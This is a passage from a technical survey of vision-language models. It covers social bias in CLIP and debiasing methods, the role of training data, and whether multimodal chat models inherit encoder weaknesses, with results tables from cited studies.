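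This difference makes bias harder to remove. Suppose a correction, like the projections used against background cues, deletes the direction along which the texts encode gender. If the images encode gender along another direction, their components along the deleted one may reflect useful content. The correction then removes part of what matched the image to the text but leaves the gender information in the image. CLIP-clip, an earlier method, has a similar problem. It finds the dimensions of the image embeddings that contain the most information about gender and deletes the same dimensions from the texts. On one CLIP model, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 59.6%.

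Zhang and colleagues argue that debiasing only the text or only the image misaligns the two. The algebra does not support this for an exact projection, because removing the same direction from the text, the image or both gives the same score before rescaling. The misalignment must therefore come from removing the wrong direction, rescaling or using a less exact correction.

Their own method adds a small network after CLIP's frozen encoders. The network estimates the biased part of each embedding, and the method subtracts it. One training loss aligns the text and image biases. For each matching image-text pair, it compares the text's biased part with recent texts and the image's with recent images, then penalises differences between the two patterns of similarity. The other loss swaps the attribute in a caption, for example "female" for "male", and trains the debiased versions of both captions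 to match images as the original caption did.

After training on FairFace, the method reduced MaxSkew for gender on that dataset from 0.218 to 0.080. If half the people in the collection were men, this would be like going from 62% men in the top results to 54%. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%. But on FACET, whose images show whole people instead of cropped faces, MaxSkew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446.

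The bias-alignment loss contributed little to the result for gender, where MaxSkew was 0.095 without it and 0.167 without the caption-swapping loss. It mattered more for race, where the full method reduced MaxSkew from 0.528 to 0.353, but only to 0.492 without bias alignment. However, this loss aligns one bias with another so that the method can subtract both, and does not reward a smaller modality gap.

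Debiasing both encoders may also be unnecessary. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) debiased CLIP's encoders one at a time and found more gender bias in the image encoder. Debiasing only that encoder left a gender gap of 0.00 in one test and 0.08 in another, compared with 0.00 and 0.07 after debiasing the whole model.

A mismatch between images and texts can also hide bias. In *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using datasets in which a growing share of the patients with the condition were men. They tried to describe each classifier as a weighted sum of word embeddings. This method detected artificial changes in brightness, but the weights for "male" and "female" did not track the bias. The researchers suspect that the features describing sex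 do not match between images and words. If so, closer semantic alignment would make this bias easier to find but would not reduce it.

### Newer corrections and their costs

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects only the queries that seem sensitive. The method finds the best match for a query, then compares that match's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set of demographic descriptions. It treats the query as sensitive if the first similarity exceeds the second by less than 0.02. For example, similarities of 0.27 and 0.26 would trigger the correction, while 0.27 and 0.15 would not.

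The method then adjusts the encoder for that one query. It rewards matches that a larger CLIP model also rates highly and, for sensitive queries, penalises matches from groups that dominate the top results. The table compares it with the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same CLIP model. Both methods used labelled faces from UTKFace, so the other two collections test whether the correction carries over to other data. All figures except accuracy are MaxSkew.

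| | UTKFace | FairFace | FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, original CLIP | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| Gender, Zhang and colleagues | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 | 68.0% |
| Gender, Han and colleagues | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 70.4% |
| Age, original CLIP | 0.421 | 0.657 | 0.744 | 68.3% |
| Age, Zhang and colleagues | 0.414 | 0.606 | 0.746 | 67.6% |
| Age, Han and colleagues | 0.151 | 0.641 | 0.742 | 70.4% |

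The newer method's gender correction still works very well on FACET, but its age correction almost disappears outside UTKFace. Success on familiar faces is therefore a poor predictor of how a correction will perform elsewhere, even for the same method. The 2-point gain on ImageNet probably comes from the larger CLIP model that supplies the reward, which scores 75.6% by itself. The method's main drawback is the computation it requires, because every query needs several training steps and a second model. The accuracy figures are for standard ImageNet, so they do not measure how debiasing affects accuracy on sketches or photographs from new sources.

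Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, avoid training. They point out that some earlier projections delete the subject of a query along with the bias. If the embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" are c + g and c − g, where c represents the doctor and g the gender, then a projection that removes everything the two prompts span also removes c, which is half their sum. Lian and colleagues target only the difference between the prompts, 2g, and leave c intact.

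They also prove a limit on the damage. If ℓ is 1 minus the cosine between an embedding before and after debiasing, the similarity of an image and a text can change by at most

√(2ℓ_image) + √(2ℓ_text)

This guarantee is loose relative to CLIP's cosine similarities. If debiasing leaves each embedding with a cosine of 0.99 to its original, the guarantee only limits the change in image-caption similarity to 0.28, which is more than the average similarity of 0.22 between an image and its caption. To guarantee a change of less than 0.03, both cosines would have to be about 0.9999. Lian and colleagues report that task performance held up in their experiments, which is more informative than the guarantee.

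*IndicFairFace* (2026), which targets bias between regions of India, also reports a small loss of accuracy from debiasing. One model's average accuracy over 35 classification benchmarks fell by 0.13%.

### Bias in the training data

The main rival explanation is that models learn social bias from how often different groups appear with particular words in the training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in that dataset. People perceived as men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with these words 206% more often than predicted, and people perceived as Black 51% more often, while people perceived as White appeared with them 22% less often.

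Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such patterns predict a model's gender bias. For 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the proportion of women in the accompanying images. They compared this with how much closer each word lay to images of women than to images of men in a CLIP model trained on the dataset. A linear fit explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation, depending on the test images, which they summarise as 60–70% of gender bias.

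That percentage describes differences between words, not the share of bias that the data causes. If a model doubled every word's bias, the line would be twice as steep but would explain the same percentage. Model bias could also have partly shaped the data, because LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to select the pairs. Ramos and colleagues cite a finding that CLIP matches images of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". A filter with that bias could discard correctly captioned pictures of women.

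The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. The crime-related words also fail to predict the result of Liang and colleagues' test, where White faces received the most crime-related labels. OpenAI trained the model in that test on different data, but the comparison suggests that harmful labels depend on more than how often words and groups appear together.

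*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compared 131 CLIP models on 26 association tests. The choice of training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets built with data filtering networks, which select closely matching image-text pairs, had effect sizes 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word. Models trained on LAION had effect sizes 0.33 higher than those trained on CC12M.

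Selecting better-matched pairs therefore coincided with more measured bias, the opposite of what the alignment view predicts. But the 26 tests include harmless associations that a good model should learn, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and these grew stronger as models became more accurate on other tasks. For gender, more accurate models had more positive associations with men in two of the four combinations of images and text. A pooled effect size combines these gender results with the increase in harmless associations.

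Stronger evidence about cause comes from changing the data. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models on original and balanced versions of a web dataset. Their algorithm chooses a weight q for each example so that, on average,

q (s − π) y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the example shows a man and 0 if it shows a woman, π is the desired proportion of men, and y is 1 if the example involves a given occupation. Suppose 80 of 100 pilots are men and π is 0.5. Giving each man a weight of 0.25 and each woman a weight of 1 balances the sum, because 80 × 0.25 × 0.5 equals 20 × 1 × 0.5. In practice, the algorithm removed about 10% of the examples.

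The effect was measured by having a SigLIP model choose whether an image of a random man or a random woman matched an occupation, such as "nurse". The score is the largest difference for any occupation between how often the model chose men and how often it chose women.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
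| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, the model chose one gender 69% of the time before balancing and 65% after. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and caption retrieval also improved. With less carefully filtered data, balancing still helped classification but hurt retrieval, because it removed many photographs of people.

The timing of the balancing affected two kinds of bias differently. When an image gave no evidence of gender, a model's preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so a short round of fine-tuning is less effective against them.

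These experiments show that the training data causes part of the bias, but not what causes the 72% to 88% that remained after balancing. Much of that could still come from the data, because balancing breaks only the links that its labels cover. A model can still associate pilots with men if cockpits resemble machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. Adding such indirect cues to the balancing reduced the general preference for one gender but weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

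Liang and colleagues also intervened, and found that moving the embeddings can change how often the model assigns harmful labels. This does not show that the original gap caused those labels, because the shift itself favours some labels over others. The LAION-400M audit and the comparison of 131 models provide only correlations, but their results, like those of the balancing experiments, indicate that the data matters.

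## Do chat models built on contrastive encoders inherit the weakness?

A chat model that accepts images cannot recover details that its image encoder fails to record. But it does not necessarily inherit a poor match between image embeddings and class texts, because it does not compare the two. Tests of whole chat models rarely show which part caused a mistake. By late 2026, the leading models correctly answered nearly all the questions in a test of simple tasks, and most of their remaining errors involved visual perception.

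### From image features to words

These models join an image encoder, often one from CLIP or SigLIP, to a language model. The encoder computes a vector of features for each patch of the image. A connector converts those features into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. In the simplest case the connector is linear, and with hᵢ for the features of patch i, its output is

zᵢ = W hᵢ + b

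The language model receives these vectors together with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the system on images with questions and answers, a step called visual instruction tuning. It minimises

L = −Σₗ log P(yₗ | z₁, …, zₙ, question, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

where yₗ is token l of the correct answer. In LLaVA, a family of open chat models, this training changes the connector and the language model but leaves the image encoder frozen.

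This process doesn't use CLIP's text encoder or cosine similarity. A constant offset between images and texts doesn't matter, because the connector's bias can cancel it. If every patch vector moved by v, the connector's output would be W(hᵢ + v) + b = W hᵢ + (b + Wv), so subtracting Wv from b would leave the language model's input unchanged. Image features still have to match words in meaning, but the connector and the language model learn that match during instruction tuning.

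Suppose a photograph shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a chat model says the weather is rainy. Any of three failures could produce this same answer. The encoder may not have recorded the sunlight. It may have recorded it, but the connector may have produced vectors that the language model does not associate with "sunny". Or the language model may have received good evidence of sunshine and answered "rainy" anyway, because umbrellas usually go with rain.

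Chat models may do better than CLIP because they usually receive the patch features. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found left-right information in these features that could not be retrieved from the final embedding with captions.

### CLIP and LLaVA with the same encoder

In 2024, Tu and colleagues compared CLIP and SigLIP with LLaVA models that used the same image encoders. The test images came from ImageNet-D, which a text-to-image model generated with varied backgrounds, textures and materials. Each question offered the correct class and three wrong ones that a classifier had ranked highest in a separate selection step. The table shows accuracy on the images with varied backgrounds for LLaVA with Vicuna, one of three language models in the comparison.

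| Classifier that picked the wrong options | CLIP | LLaVA with CLIP's encoder | SigLIP | LLaVA with SigLIP's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| SigLIP | 23% | 57% | 65% | 59% |
| CLIP | 14% | 57% | 69% | 59% |

In the last row, LLaVA scores 43 points higher than CLIP with the same frozen encoder, so the image features must contain information that the comparison with class texts did not use. However, the margin exaggerates the difference, because the wrong options are the incorrect classes that CLIP ranks highest and were not chosen to mislead LLaVA. CLIP can be right only if it ranks the true class above every other class, which is why it scores below the 25% expected from guessing.

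SigLIP's results show that adding a language model can also lose information. SigLIP beat every LLaVA model built on its encoder, on all three lists of options and all three types of image, even when the wrong options were the ones SigLIP ranked highest. The choice of language model mattered too. In the last row, LLaVA with CLIP's encoder scored 57% with Vicuna but 37% with Mistral.

### An audit across three tasks

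In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on image classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and question answering. They used ImageNet-A, objects with misleading words attached, and generated pictures of animals in odd situations. To make the animal pictures, an algorithm evolved prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". It favoured prompts with a high attack success rate:

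attack success rate = images that a target classifier gets wrong / images generated

The final prompts exceeded 84%. CLIP classified 38.25% of the animal pictures correctly, while guessing among ten animals would get 10%. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on natural images, scoring 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading words. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall.

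Accuracy also fell in segmentation and question answering. The chat models that combined SigLIP's encoder with the language model Gemma 2 were comparatively stable. BLIP-2 models that used the language model OPT lost more accuracy on the animal pictures than those that used FLAN-T5, so the encoder alone does not determine robustness.

Jia and colleagues attribute the failures on animal pictures to fragile alignment between images and text, but they did not measure alignment. The odd prompts changed the pictures but not the class texts, so a weak image encoder could explain the same errors. The algorithm also used CLIP's own similarity score to check that each picture still showed the right animal. If fog hid the dog and CLIP still scored the picture as a match, the test would count a bad picture as a model's mistake.

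The evidence about misleading words is more specific. Heatmaps showed CLIP's encoder shifting its focus from the object to the writing, and some attention heads (components that combine information from different patches) responded disproportionately to text. A chat model that uses this encoder could inherit that weakness. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the attention heads for ImageNet-A or the animal pictures. They kept the encoders frozen and added a different decoder or language model for each task, so some of the losses may come from those additions.

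### Misleading cues in SpuriVerse

Misleading cues can fool chat models as well as CLIP. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from real mistakes instead of choosing cues in advance:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which errors a misleading cue might explain and selected 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
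3. For each accepted error, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator drew ten pictures of each.
4. The researchers kept a pattern if at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 patterns, such as labelling a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In 37% of them, the model answered about the most prominent object in the scene, which does not necessarily involve an association learned in training.

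With only ten pictures per scene, a pattern can pass the last step by chance. If a cue had no effect and a model scored 50% with and without it, the pattern would pass 13% of the time. With three models whose errors were independent, it would pass for at least one of them 35% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier, and the table shows some of the results. The ordinary questions were chosen at random from the same benchmarks.

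| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original images, so something biased them towards wrong answers. GPT-4o's 15.3% score means little because the questions came from its errors. The other models' scores suggest they share many of its weaknesses, although human reviewers could have missed a few faulty answer keys.

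A warning in the prompt to describe possible misleading features and avoid relying on them raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points. The warning added no information about the image, so GPT-4o must already have had enough visual evidence to answer some of the questions it missed without the warning. Its errors on those questions came from how it used the evidence rather than from what the encoder had recorded.

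Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some patterns and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, original images | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, original images | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
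| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images raised accuracy on unfamiliar patterns by about 40 points and lowered it on ordinary questions by 14 to 17. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to consider the whole scene, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. But the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would help on SpuriVerse and hurt elsewhere. Testing them on the generated pictures without the cue could distinguish these explanations. A model that considers the whole scene should still do well on those pictures, while one that avoids obvious answers should do worse.

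### A limit on the damage from a shift

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derive a limit on how much a chat model can deteriorate when images or questions change. They start from mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and define effective mutual information as

EMI = I(query; model's response) − I(query; correct response)

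The subtraction has a similar purpose to the baseline in effective robustness. Medical questions may call for a narrower range of answers than everyday ones, so the first term alone would not be comparable between the two. The main bound is

EMI(tuning data) − EMI(new data) ≤ H ( √D_image + √D_text ) + 8 Δ^(1/4)

D_image and D_text are Jensen-Shannon divergences that measure how much the images and the questions, respectively, differ between the two datasets. Each is zero when there is no difference. H is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct response and the model's response to any query. Δ limits how far the model's responses, taken as a whole, differ from the correct ones on the two datasets.

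Suppose H is 4, D_image is 0.04, D_text is 0 and Δ is 0.0001. The bound is then 4 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.6. If the questions shift as much as the images, the bound rises to 2.4. The Δ term can easily dominate. When Δ is 0.01, that term is 2.5 even if neither the images nor the questions have changed.

This version of the bound assumes that the two datasets pair images with questions in the same way and that the correct answers to each query do not change. The first assumption rules out a shift in images alone, which the paper presents as a special case without addressing the conflict. If the questions stay the same, and so do the images paired with each question, then the images as a whole cannot change. A more general theorem drops both assumptions and adds terms for changes in the pairing and in the answers.

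Oh and colleagues tested four LLaVA models under 61 shifts. They blurred images or added frost, introduced typing errors or replaced words, used less familiar photographs, and translated the questions into six languages. Larger shifts generally hurt performance more, and changing images and questions together hurt it more than changing either alone. The estimated loss of EMI correlated with the simpler bound at 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones. EMI also correlated with how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a model's answer to a reference answer, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.79.

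The correlations show that the bound's terms help predict deterioration, but not that the theorem's assumptions hold. The bound also does not isolate image-text alignment, because an error in the connector would appear, if at all, in Δ, along with every other cause of wrong responses. Oh and colleagues did not test shifts that involve spurious correlations.

### Leading models in late 2026

The best chat models now do well on spatial questions that many open models get wrong. In *FlowBench*, published in November, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how an object in an image might move and ask about the resulting scene, for example whether the object would then be to the left of another. The table shows results for the two leading models at their lowest reasoning setting.

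| | Real images, all questions | Real images, left or right | Simulated homes, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 37.6% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| People | 77.2% | 86.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | 95.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.3% | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 52.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on simulated scenes | 59.6% | 70.3% | 76.3% |

With more reasoning, GPT-6 Astra reached 89.9% on real images and 60.2% on simulated ones. It was better at telling left from right than contrastive encoders, which score near chance on this when they compare photographs with captions. The tasks differ, since FlowBench marks the objects with coloured dots, but the leading models don't have the same difficulty in practice. Both leading models are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot check whether a better encoder, a better connector or a better language model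 explains the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also showed models the scene after the move, so they didn't have to imagine it. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 13 points, to about 56%, which is still far below people's accuracy when they had to imagine the move. Most of the model's shortfall therefore comes from reading the image or answering the question, not from imagining the move. Fine-tuning on simulated homes improved its results on real images of tabletops by 16.9 points, which is further evidence that training data can improve performance under a shift. However, its accuracy at counting nearby objects fell from 38.2% to 29.5%.

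Consistency remains a problem even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule, since a 97% chance of success on each try gives an 89% chance of four successes in a row if the errors are independent.

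Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions around a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. One possible explanation is that the necessary detail never reached the language model, so reasoning could not restore it. But the language model could also have received the detail and misread it, then repeated the mistake however long it reasoned.

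With an open model, researchers could tell these cases apart by training simple classifiers to answer the failed questions, first from the encoder's features and then from the connector's output. If both classifiers succeeded, the problem would be in the language model. If only the first succeeded, the problem would be in the connector. If neither succeeded, the encoder would be the likely cause, and matching its features to words more closely would not help.
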